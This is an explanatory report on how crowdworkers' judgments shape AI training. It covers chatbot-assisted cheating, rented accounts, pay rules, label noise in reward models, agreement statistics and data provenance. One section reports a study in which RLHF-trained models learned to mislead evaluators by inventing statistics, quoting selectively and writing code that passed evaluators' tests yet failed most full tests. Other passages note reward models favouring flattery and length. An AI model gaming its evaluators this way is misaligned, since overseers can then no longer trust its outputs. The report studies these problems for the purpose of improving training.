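All of these figures come from surveys and research tasks, so they don't carry over directly to training data. A survey pays a dollar or two to someone the researcher may never hire again, whereas a vendor can watch a worker for months and dismiss them, which should discourage cheating. But chatbots are good at writing ideal replies to requests, and a worker paid by the task could earn far more by using one. The rate of cheating on sites such as Outlier could therefore be higher or lower than in surveys, and no vendor has published its rate.

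Velutharambath and colleagues come closest to measuring the problem of AI-written answers in training data. Of the 155 researchers they surveyed, 100 had collected written answers through crowdwork, and 38 of those had used the data to train models. Forty-four researchers had noticed AI-written answers, but that figure doesn't measure how many answers were AI-written, and the other researchers may have received none or failed to spot them. Six of the 44 kept the suspicious answers in their data without marking them, so AI text can end up in a dataset even after the buyer has noticed it.

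The chatbot's work is sometimes better than a person's. In a second study, described below, Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries suspected of being AI-written kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for human ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that in text labelling, AI models agreed with human coders more often than 165 crowdworkers did, even though the researchers had disabled pasting.

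A buyer that only wants correct labels may therefore lose little except money, since using the chatbot directly would have cost less. A developer collecting human preferences loses more, because it would get a chatbot's preferences instead. AI summaries also resembled one another much more than human ones did, so a dataset full of them is less varied. Workers whose job is to find a model's mistakes are unlikely to find many by asking a similar model.

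### Rented accounts and false credentials

A person using someone else's account can be harder to detect than a chatbot. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found people trading Mechanical Turk worker IDs on Facebook. Answers that looked automated came from people in other countries who spoke little or no English.

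Reporters from AlgorithmWatch investigated the trade in Outlier accounts by taking part in it. One of them, using the name Bartolome and a Spanish phone number, contacted "Felix", who had a Kenyan number and wanted to open an account in Bartolome's name. Felix connected through a residential proxy, which routes traffic through somebody's home connection, because platforms recognise ordinary location-hiding services more easily. Outlier's confirmation code arrived on the Spanish phone. The reporters stopped when the site asked for photo ID, so the experiment does not show whether the account would have passed.

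Bartolome also tried to buy a finished account. The seller took $70, then another $30 for a "fraud extension", and demanded $50 more without delivering anything, so some sellers in this market are evidently defrauding the people who come to buy fraudulent accounts.

The reporters then advertised for people to work on a European account in return for 40% of the earnings. Six Kenyans replied. One said the owner of the account he was using, in Canada, let him keep half. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that its checks work at least some of the time. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity, looks for suspicious behaviour and investigates accounts that its systems flag.

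In *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) found similar methods among the 34 people they interviewed in Bangladesh, who worked mainly through Upwork and Fiverr. Some posed as American freelancers, using borrowed IDs and software that hid their location, to cope with low pay and with platforms that they felt favoured workers elsewhere.

Someone who fakes their location can still do good work. A Kenyan mathematician can solve an equation as well as a Canadian one, and the man with the Canadian account believed that good work kept an account open. The harm is clearer if the buyer asked for Spanish idiom or knowledge of Canadian law. Renting accounts also undermines the other checks, because a platform records test results and error rates by account. One person may pass the entry test, a second may build a good record, and a third may do today's tasks. The person doing the work also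 has a reason to hurry if the account's owner takes half the money.

The best-known case of low-quality work at a large vendor involves Scale AI and Google. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 investigation by the magazine Inc., which obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a project that was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI. According to the documents, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT between March 2023 and April 2024.

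A former queue manager told Inc. that Google wanted people with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees. Scale's staff once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team, which had too few reviewers to catch them all. Many were paid, and some whom Scale removed came back by hiding their location. Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, an AI detector, although such tools are unreliable on short texts. Scale also excluded workers from certain countries, including Kenya and Venezuela. This would have shut out honest workers there without stopping anyone who rented an American account.

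Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. The documents and the former workers' statements are good evidence that a lot of spam entered the project, but they don't show how much reached Google. The story and Scale AI's reply could both be partly true if reviewers removed most of the spam.

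Scale's efforts to remove cheats also hurt honest workers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets that labelled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Other files listed people the company had "mistakenly banned".

### How pay rules can lower quality

Some poor work comes from honest people responding sensibly to the rules. The best American evidence about those rules comes from the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, which surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025.

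The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints may be overrepresented. Only 19% of respondents were independent contractors, and the rest were full-time or part-time employees of vendors and staffing firms. The results are therefore weaker evidence about gig workers than the sample size suggests.

About 69% of respondents had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One reviewer of YouTube videos had five minutes to check a video that might last three hours. If the check took ten minutes, the company still paid for only five. A former Outlier worker described two-hour sessions spent trying to make an AI fail, with no pay for anyone who didn't succeed. Such a rule gives workers a reason to report a trivial failure as a serious one.

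In the survey, 56% of contractors said they weren't paid for training time, compared with 10% of full-time employees. When training is unpaid, workers lose earning time by reading the instructions carefully. About 46% of respondents said they were assigned tasks without adequate training at least several times a week, which is a serious problem. The survey's headline figure, that 87% are regularly assigned such tasks, includes 37% who said it happened only "sometimes".

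**Unclear scoring.** Only 14% thought the standards for keeping their job were completely clear. A worker who doesn't know why a reviewer rejected an answer can't correct the mistake next time, and may start writing whatever seems to please reviewers. Workers are well placed to notice confusing instructions because they have to follow them, and one fact-checker guessed that bad instructions cause 75% of poor or unusable work.

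**Sudden removal.** About 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker was locked out for three months until a manager intervened, and concluded that an automatic flag had caused it. Platforms say they keep the reasons secret so that scammers can't learn from them. That is a fair reason to withhold details of fraud detection, but it doesn't justify refusing to tell an honest worker which answer was wrong.

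AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a similar situation outside the United States. Its reporters contacted over 200 workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50, most of whom trained language models for Outlier or its competitors. John, a British literature student, did 36 hours of paid work for Outlier at $15 an hour and 12 hours of unpaid training. Even if all his paid hours were at the full rate, he averaged $11.25 an hour across all 48 hours.

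An American teacher with a PhD told the reporters they spent two hours revising a document for Outlier. The system flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but couldn't find the other before the timer ran out, and received no pay. Not every project withheld pay when time ran out. Where that rule applies, a worker near the deadline is better off submitting a weak answer that the system will accept than continuing to improve a good one.

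These accounts are good evidence that the rules exist and that workers think they harm quality. Neither investigation compared the accuracy of work done under different rules, so the harm is plausible but unmeasured. A vendor could measure it cheaply by giving some workers five minutes and others ten for the same task, then comparing their scores on gold questions.

### What improves the data

The evidence about instructions and screening is better because researchers have tested both. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 720 people on Prolific to different versions of the summary task. They estimated AI use at 27.6% without precautions, and at 15.9% when they told people directly not to use AI and showed the text as an image, which is harder to copy. Asking people to write "in your own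 words" had little effect.

Fewer AI answers did not mean better answers, however. Among the summaries that seemed to be human, those by people told not to use AI contained fewer essential keywords. Xu and Malkin had a worse result when they disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29% gave useless replies, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies.

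Screening has a clearer benefit. Zhang and colleagues asked people how ethical it was to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 among Mechanical Turk participants and 0.86 among people tested in person. Excluding everyone who had failed a detection test lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person result. They advise researchers to keep changing the tests, because advance knowledge of them allowed one agent to escape detection.

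The case for higher pay is less clear. In experiments on Mechanical Turk, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them more accurately. In 2015 Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for accurate work improved quality on some tasks but not others. Bonuses can help only if extra effort improves the work and the platform can recognise good work, and today they could also reward workers who submit a chatbot's answers. Paying for training and for the full time a task takes might work better than raising the rate, because workers would no longer earn less for their time by being careful.

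Keeping experienced workers may also improve quality. For *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) collected thousands of crowdworkers' judgments about whether public statements were true. The workers often agreed with expert fact-checkers, and their judgments improved over time. A platform that removes a good worker by mistake has to replace them with someone who lacks that practice.

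## How workers' judgments shape a trained model

Some worker mistakes get past every check and into the training data. Their effect on the finished model depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether workers err at random or in the same direction. Random mistakes mostly cancel out in a large dataset, but a shared preference for long or confident answers remains, and training can exaggerate it.

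### From choices to rewards

Developers usually turn preference comparisons into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, r, called its reward. The chance that a worker prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x))

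The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If two answers are equally good, the difference is zero and the probability is 50%. If workers prefer A 80% of the time, the difference is the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or about 1.39.

A developer sees only the workers' choices, so training has to infer the answers' scores from them. It adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a heavy penalty whenever a rejected answer scores much higher than the chosen one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes asking workers to rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons.

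If workers report the wrong choice with probability e on every question, a reported choice of A can come from a worker who prefers A and reports correctly or from one who prefers B and reports incorrectly. The observed chance of choosing A is then e + (1 − 2e)p, where p is the true chance of preferring A. With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, the observed chance is 0.68, and the reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

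A still beats B as long as workers are right more often than wrong, but the developer needs roughly three times as many comparisons to be equally sure of the order. The errors also shrink large gaps much more than small ones. If workers are wrong 20% of the time, no answer can win more than 80% of its comparisons, however good it is. An answer that 99% of people actually prefer should have a lead of 4.60, but its measured lead would be only 1.35. A dangerous answer can therefore look only moderately worse than a safe one.

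*CleanRM* (2026) points out that workers' error rate varies, which makes their errors harder for developers to correct than if the rate were known and constant. Most people will reject an answer that ignores an explicit instruction, but they find it harder to choose between a practical answer and a sympathetic one. The paper calls it an open problem to learn from labels with such uneven errors when only a few reliable labels are available as a guide.

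### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers have tested the effect of random errors by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in part of a dataset. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), reward models performed about as well as before until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a similar experiment on HH-RLHF, the human feedback dataset Anthropic released in 2022. With 30% of labels swapped, one reward model still picked the better answer more than 61% of the time, but the average gap between the scores for good and bad answers shrank steadily as errors increased.

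The formula predicts this pattern. Accuracy measures only which answer gets the higher score, and random errors shrink the gap between the scores without reversing their order. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, a drop that a developer's quality audit would probably miss.

Other experiments found that label errors did more damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reported that random errors in 25% of labels lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84.3% to 80.4%. *PaTaRM* (2025) found that the best performance of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model declined steadily with only 10% to 20% of labels flipped. The experiments used different models and data, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

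More data seems to help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of which had a different label from the error-free version. Performance still improved as comparisons were added, and it followed the same kind of curve, though a little less regularly.

All these experiments used errors that a computer inserted at random. For real datasets, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates error rates of 1.4% in one dataset, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in a collection of preferences from online forums. The statistical method behind these estimates had no known correct answers to check against, so it may have counted honest differences of taste as mistakes.

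### Biases that workers share

Suppose a short answer, A, is slightly better than a long one, B, and 60% of workers would choose A on its merits. The true reward gap between them is 0.41. If workers' preference for longer answers adds 0.7 to B's score, only 43% will choose A. After 100 comparisons the developer may still be unsure which answer is better, but after a million it will be confident that B is.

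*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that workers' biases carry over into trained models. Workers choose longer answers more often than shorter ones, and training on human feedback greatly amplifies a slight tilt towards length, because even a small bonus for padding applies every time the chatbot writes an answer. Workers also tend to reward flattery.

A developer can penalise length, but people sometimes need a long answer. In one experiment cited in *One Bias After Another* (2026), two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on requests where workers favoured the longer reply. The paper mainly argues that suppressing one bias pushes training towards others that remain. It also compared short and long versions of correct answers to school maths questions, and found that some newer reward models overcorrect and score the verbose versions lower.

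Workers are not the only source of these biases, because a reward model can also learn preferences that most people don't have when asked directly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of tests on features such as flattery and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The paper traces the problem to the training data, where the features appeared more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones.

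Developers can detect some exploitation of errors by splitting their data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's paper on an early chatbot, describes training one reward model on each half of the comparisons. The researchers trained chatbots with the first reward model and scored them with both. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores were higher because the chatbots had started to benefit from quirks in its half of the data. This test would miss workers' preference for long answers, because it would appear in both halves.

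### Agreement and kappa

Developers often judge the quality of human feedback by how often two people make the same choice. The raw percentage is hard to interpret because two people choosing between two answers by coin toss would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

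The early figures come from small workforces. The 40 or so contractors OpenAI used for InstructGPT had to pass a test of how well they recognised harmful answers and the preferences of different groups. A second group of workers from the same vendors, who did not take the test and produced no training data, agreed with one another slightly more often than the first group did.

Anthropic hired American workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification to chat with its models and choose the better of two answers at each turn. It then focused on the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data, and assessed them by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. It also hired workers on Upwork, where it found that paying by the hour made it easier to encourage very high-quality work. Anthropic did not select workers for agreement, and when it later compared their choices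 with those of its researchers, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which it called poor.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Number of options | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019, positive-sounding text | Researchers and Scale AI workers | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI, 2019, summaries | Researchers and Scale AI workers | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| OpenAI, 2020, summaries | Workers and workers | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
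| InstructGPT, 2022, screened | Workers and workers | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, 2022, unscreened | Workers and workers | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers and workers | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

The kappas here assume that people choose every option equally often. By this measure, the 46% agreement in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was about as good as Anthropic's 63%, because people are less likely to agree by chance when they have four options.

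An agreement rate also implies an accuracy rate, if every question has one right answer and people make mistakes independently. Two people who are each right with probability a agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 63% then implies about 75% accuracy, and 73% implies about 84%. However, Anthropic's 63% figure compares workers with researchers. If the researchers were always right, the workers' accuracy would be 63% rather than 75%.

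*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports data that can be used to check whether people's errors are independent. Workers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and with researchers equally often. That is the rate expected if everyone was independently right 83% of the time, in which case the majority of three workers should match a researcher 78% of the time. The actual figure was 77%, which is consistent with independent errors. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed the comparisons, and 65% to 80% of the time otherwise. This suggests that many of their disagreements were probably oversights, although discussion can also lead people to give in.

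A high published kappa can overstate how much workers agreed, because developers may calculate it after discarding the ratings that differ most. Nvidia hired about 1,000 workers through Scale AI for *HelpSteer2* (2024). The kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after Nvidia removed unreliable workers and kept only the three closest ratings of each answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for Nvidia's next dataset, after also discarding cases where even the three closest ratings were far apart.

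With five people and two options, at least three will always agree, so the same rule would produce perfect agreement even if they answered by tossing coins. Nvidia's scales have more options, which weakens the effect, but the final figures are still a poor measure of how much the original workers agreed.

### When disagreement isn't a mistake

A user asks a chatbot whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 53 words long and another is 356. Workers disagreed about which answer was better, and there is no reason to think either side made a mistake. The example comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined two datasets where several workers judged each pair of answers. Workers preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

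The researchers classified 100 of these disagreements from each dataset. More than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Factual errors and other obvious faults contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. The classification also required judgment. When the researchers independently sorted further examples, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only about 0.6. Even so, the formula for turning agreement into accuracy makes no sense for many of these questions, because they have no single right answer.

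Ordinary reward models hide disagreement between workers. One that the team trained to predict scores on a five-point scale rated the preferred answer an average of 1.57 points higher than the alternative when workers agreed, and 1.22 points higher when they disagreed. A chatbot trained with this model would be pushed almost as strongly towards an answer that divided workers as towards one they all preferred.

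Workers may sometimes have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two descriptions of the same way to sabotage a nuclear reactor. When people rated two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency would not average out. The comparison of equivalent prompts used only seven pairs, too few to estimate how common the problem is.

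How a developer should handle disagreement among workers depends on why it hired them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between workers who extend the developer's own judgment, workers who provide evidence about what is helpful or harmful, and workers who have authority as members of the public. If workers are applying the developer's rules to more cases than its staff could handle, a worker who departs from them has made an error. But if workers have the right to a say in how a chatbot discusses religion, deleting the minority's answers denies those workers their say.

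### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident writing makes mistakes harder to notice. They first had one group of Prolific workers score 900 answers for overall quality and another group check them for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most, much more than factual errors did.

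The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write cautiously or with authority. Workers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Tone | Answers in which workers found a factual error | Answers in which researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but workers found the fewest in them. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone and knew what they were testing, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Carelessness seems unlikely to explain the missed errors, because in more than 97% of cases in the first experiment, workers gave a lower score to an answer that belonged to a different question.

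The short time workers spent on the task may be a better explanation. They earned £0.60 for checking each pair of answers for several kinds of error, with instructions to look up facts. Their median pay was over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. This is weak evidence that the training method caused the assertiveness, because the models differed in many other ways.

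### Models that became better at persuading people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared the same models before and after RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests.

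The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using one reward model based on public votes from a website where people compare chatbots and another based on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too little human feedback for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who usually wrote a few simple tests of their own.

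| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but they became more persuasive. In the reading task, the trained model sometimes invented statistics or quoted only the parts of the passage that supported a wrong answer. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator had written.

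The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and put in at least as much effort after the models' training as before. Error rates rose for most of them, so the result can't be due to a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers in a further experiment, the models improved at the task and misled people far less. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

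The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which nobody can read carefully in three minutes. With an hour, evaluators would presumably have caught more mistakes. The models were also small and are now old. The experiment shows that ordinary training on approval can make a model more misleading, but it did not measure how often this happens in current commercial chatbots.

### Whose preferences count

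For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 Prolific workers, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 models and rate their answers. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only ratings from people in the United States were counted, and Mistral's small model rose seven places when only ratings from people in Africa were counted.

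The researchers then simulated a developer's decision about whom to ask. They drew groups of raters at random, used each group's ratings to pick its favourite model, and calculated how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to make a poor choice. Groups of 100 white Americans chose well for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white. The most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of Americans who saw its answer beside three others.

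PRISM shows that the choice of participants can change which finished model a developer prefers, but it does not show that this choice changes a model during training. All the participants spoke English, and many were white, Western and educated, so the full range of opinion is probably wider than the study recorded.

Diverse workers can express their preferences only if the answers they see differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among answers that reflected different values, such as religious or secular advice. The team, mostly at Meta, compared these choices with 21 models' replies to the same requests. The models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of people.

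When a model wrote four answers to the same request, as developers commonly have it do for comparisons, only 15% of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. A worker who wanted such an answer would usually not have found one. Instructing the model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Training on answers collected this way also taught models the less common values much better.

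Hiring experts instead of ordinary crowdworkers also changes the data. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the two groups' judgments and found large disagreements about individual answers, but both groups ranked the tested models in the same order. A company that wants to know which model is best might therefore get the same result from either group. A company training a reward model might not, because the training uses every individual label.

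### How a vendor's decisions could reach the model

The experiments on PRISM and on expert labels show that who is recruited affects the data and which model is chosen. There is no good public evidence of how a vendor's switch from recruiting in one country to another, say from Kenya to the United States, has affected a commercial chatbot.

The questions workers are asked can affect how often they agree. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. For cases where such qualities conflicted, OpenAI instructed InstructGPT's workers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

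Vendors may also influence how strongly workers express a preference. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, Scale AI's workers tended to call one answer clearly better, while workers from the translation company Translated more often chose "slightly better". The researchers suspect that the companies trained their workers differently, but Translated's workers also worked on different and perhaps easier material.

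The studies of confident wording and persuasion show that people miss mistakes when they have only a few minutes. More time could plausibly help them catch more, but neither study tested this by varying the time limit. Anthropic didn't expect its workers to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Training that rewards such answers makes a model more likely to invent links.

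Workers who secretly copy the same chatbot share its mistakes, so collecting more data won't remove those mistakes. AI can also influence workers who don't simply copy it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled text, some with openly displayed AI suggestions. People who saw the suggestions didn't work faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the AI's. Models also scored much better when the researchers tested them against the labels made with AI suggestions.

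That experiment tested whether AI can change human labels, but not how those labels affect a reward model. Developers might get worse results from workers' secret use of AI than from openly buying AI labels, because they wouldn't know which labels to correct.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls the relationship between label quality and the final model's performance unclear. The evidence for the individual steps from labels to model is much stronger than the evidence for the whole chain. A vendor that halves the time workers get for a task will probably get worse judgments, but outsiders can't say how much worse the chatbot will become.

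### Alternatives to simple comparisons

Expert rubrics make a reviewer consider facts, safety and style separately, so a pleasant tone is less likely to decide the overall judgment. But the workers who missed errors in assertive answers were already using a list of specific faults. A rubric probably helps most when the reviewer has the knowledge and time to check each item.

An automatic check catches only the errors it tests for. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs automatically, but the two simple tests they used were not enough. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

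AI feedback means having one model judge another's answers. It is cheap, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that AI judges are more reliable than people in mathematics and coding. In that project, people working with AI produced better training data than people working alone. The AI judges also had strong biases. GPT-4, for example, tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it.

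An AI judge is also not fully independent of human judgment, since its own training may have relied on human feedback. Replacing 1,000 workers with one AI judge removes their careless mistakes but applies the judge's bias to every comparison. This trade-off is reasonable for checking algebra, but not for deciding how to comfort a grieving person, unless people regularly test the judge on such questions.

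Other researchers keep the disagreement in the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes some models that estimate how reliable each worker is and others that predict different rewards for different people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. The model recognised questions that divide people much better than ordinary reward models did. On such questions, a chatbot could ask what the user wants or present both sides.

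These models make the most sense for stable differences in taste. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, they can't recover a preference that a worker never had. The developer still has to decide which differences to respect. Adjusting the length of an answer to suit the user is harmless, but safety rules about sabotaging a reactor should not vary with users' opinions.

### How much training still depends on hired judgment

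Developers don't publish enough about their training data for anyone to calculate how much of it comes from hired workers. The workers' data is probably a small part of the total volume but an important part of later training, especially for behaviour that no program can check. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists even though they had the strongest models. Mercor's growth in 2026 suggests this demand has continued.

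Workers now make fewer quick choices between answers and write more rubrics and tests, which give each person's judgment more influence. A lawyer who writes a rubric may influence thousands of answers without comparing any of them, and a programmer's test can score a model's attempts indefinitely. An error in one rubric can affect every answer it scores. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preference comparisons may become less central, but argue that they still matter for safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

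Developers use human feedback to make a model do what people intend, a goal known as alignment, but the method only predicts what certain workers would approve under certain conditions. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper acknowledges that the two can differ, partly because its workers had not written most of the requests and had to guess what the user wanted. Workers' approval is still useful when good work is easy to recognise, and it is much better than no human feedback. It becomes less reliable as models take on work that a person can't check in the time allowed, because training then rewards results that look correct as much as results that are correct.

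Developers can catch some of these failures by choosing different people for the final test. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warned in 2019 that evaluating a model with the same workers who trained it was "perilous", because a good result might only mean that the model had learned to suit those workers. New evaluators with the same three-minute limit would probably miss many of the same mistakes. A few experts with several hours and access to the correct answers would test the model better, and would cost far less than giving every worker that much time.

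## Tracing training data back to its human source

Provenance is the record of who made a piece of data, how, for whom and under what permission. A developer that learns some of its data workers were copying a chatbot needs this record to find and remove their judgments. Workers need it to enforce limits on how buyers use their work, and outsiders need it to check what companies say about pay and consent.

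### A full record for one comparison

Suppose a nurse in Nairobi reads two chatbot answers about chest pain and picks the second. To train a reward model, the developer needs only the request, the two answers and her choice. A full provenance record would add nine entries, filled in here with invented details.

| Entry | Example | Where it tends to disappear | What an auditor then can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
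| Worker identifier | N-4817, a code without a name | Between vendor and developer | Whether one person made ten of the judgments or 10,000 |
| Country and qualification | Kenya, registered nurse | At the start, if someone rents an account | Whether a qualified person judged the answers |
| Pay and time | $1.20 for 6 minutes, plus 2 unpaid minutes | Unpaid time at the start, pay between vendor and developer | Whether she earned the minimum wage |
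| Instructions | Version 7, dated 3 March | When the developer merges batches | Whether an odd choice was a mistake or followed the rules |
| Consent | The text she saw and the date she agreed | Between vendor and developer | Whether she knew what the work was for |
| Permitted uses | Medical chatbots, no resale | When someone resells or merges the data | Whether a later model may use it |
| Tools used | None | At the start | Whether a person or a chatbot made the choice |
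| Reviewer | R-212, approved unchanged | Between vendor and developer | Who made the final decision |
| Transfers | Work site, vendor and developer, with dates | At every handover | Who else holds a copy |

The third column is partly guesswork, because vendors don't publish the files they deliver. It is based on contracts, workers' accounts and the few datasets that developers have released. Some buyers probably receive more than the column shows.

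The record omits facts that only the nurse knows, such as whether she asked a chatbot for help and how long she spent reading the instructions. Her two unpaid minutes of reading lower her pay from $12 an hour to $9. If she works through a Canadian's account, the site will record the wrong country, and every company that later receives the data will copy the mistake.

The vendor knows what it paid the worker and what she agreed to, but has reasons to withhold details about her from the developer. Removing her name protects her privacy, and hiding her pay protects the vendor's profit margin. Also removing the ID code that links her work together does more harm than good, because the developer then can't estimate her error rate by the Dawid–Skene method or delete her work if she turns out to be cheating.

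Developers can choose to keep more information about where their data came from. Nvidia recorded which vendor had supplied its comparisons, so it could see that Scale AI's workers expressed stronger preferences than Translated's. Kirk and colleagues went further with PRISM, publishing each rating with a code that links it to the participant's survey answers.

The last loss of information happens at the developer, where training mixes the nurse's choice with many thousands of others. Nobody can recover her choice, let alone her pay, from the finished chatbot. A developer that wants to trace a fault must therefore keep a separate log of which batches trained which version.

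Answering many questions also requires several entries about the same person. To check for underpayment, an auditor has to know where each worker lived, what they earned and how long they worked. A project could pay an average of $30 an hour while hundreds of its workers earn less than their local minimum wage.

### Six ways to audit

No existing method recovers the whole record.

| Method | What it can prove | What it misses | Who must cooperate |
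|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | What the dataset's maker claims about pay and consent | False answers, individual records | The maker |
| Industry provenance standard | That companies passed on the same description | Pay, and errors made at the start | Every company in the chain |
| Vendor audit by the buyer | Whether payroll and contracts match the vendor's promises | Work the vendor hides | Buyer and vendor |
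| Outside rating, such as Fairwork | Whether a platform meets basic labour standards | Which model received the data | Workers, and preferably managers |
| Leaks, job adverts and interviews | That a project or client existed | How typical it was | Workers or other insiders |
| Statistical tests | Copying, and sometimes training on a given text | Pay, consent and identity | Whoever holds the data or model |

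**Datasheets.** In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with written answers to standard questions, including who collected the data, how much they were paid, and how consent was obtained and can be withdrawn. The OSAI Index's *Llama 4* page lists a datasheet among the documents that count toward a model's openness rating. A datasheet is only the maker's own account, but if it makes a specific false claim about pay, workers or journalists can later disprove it.

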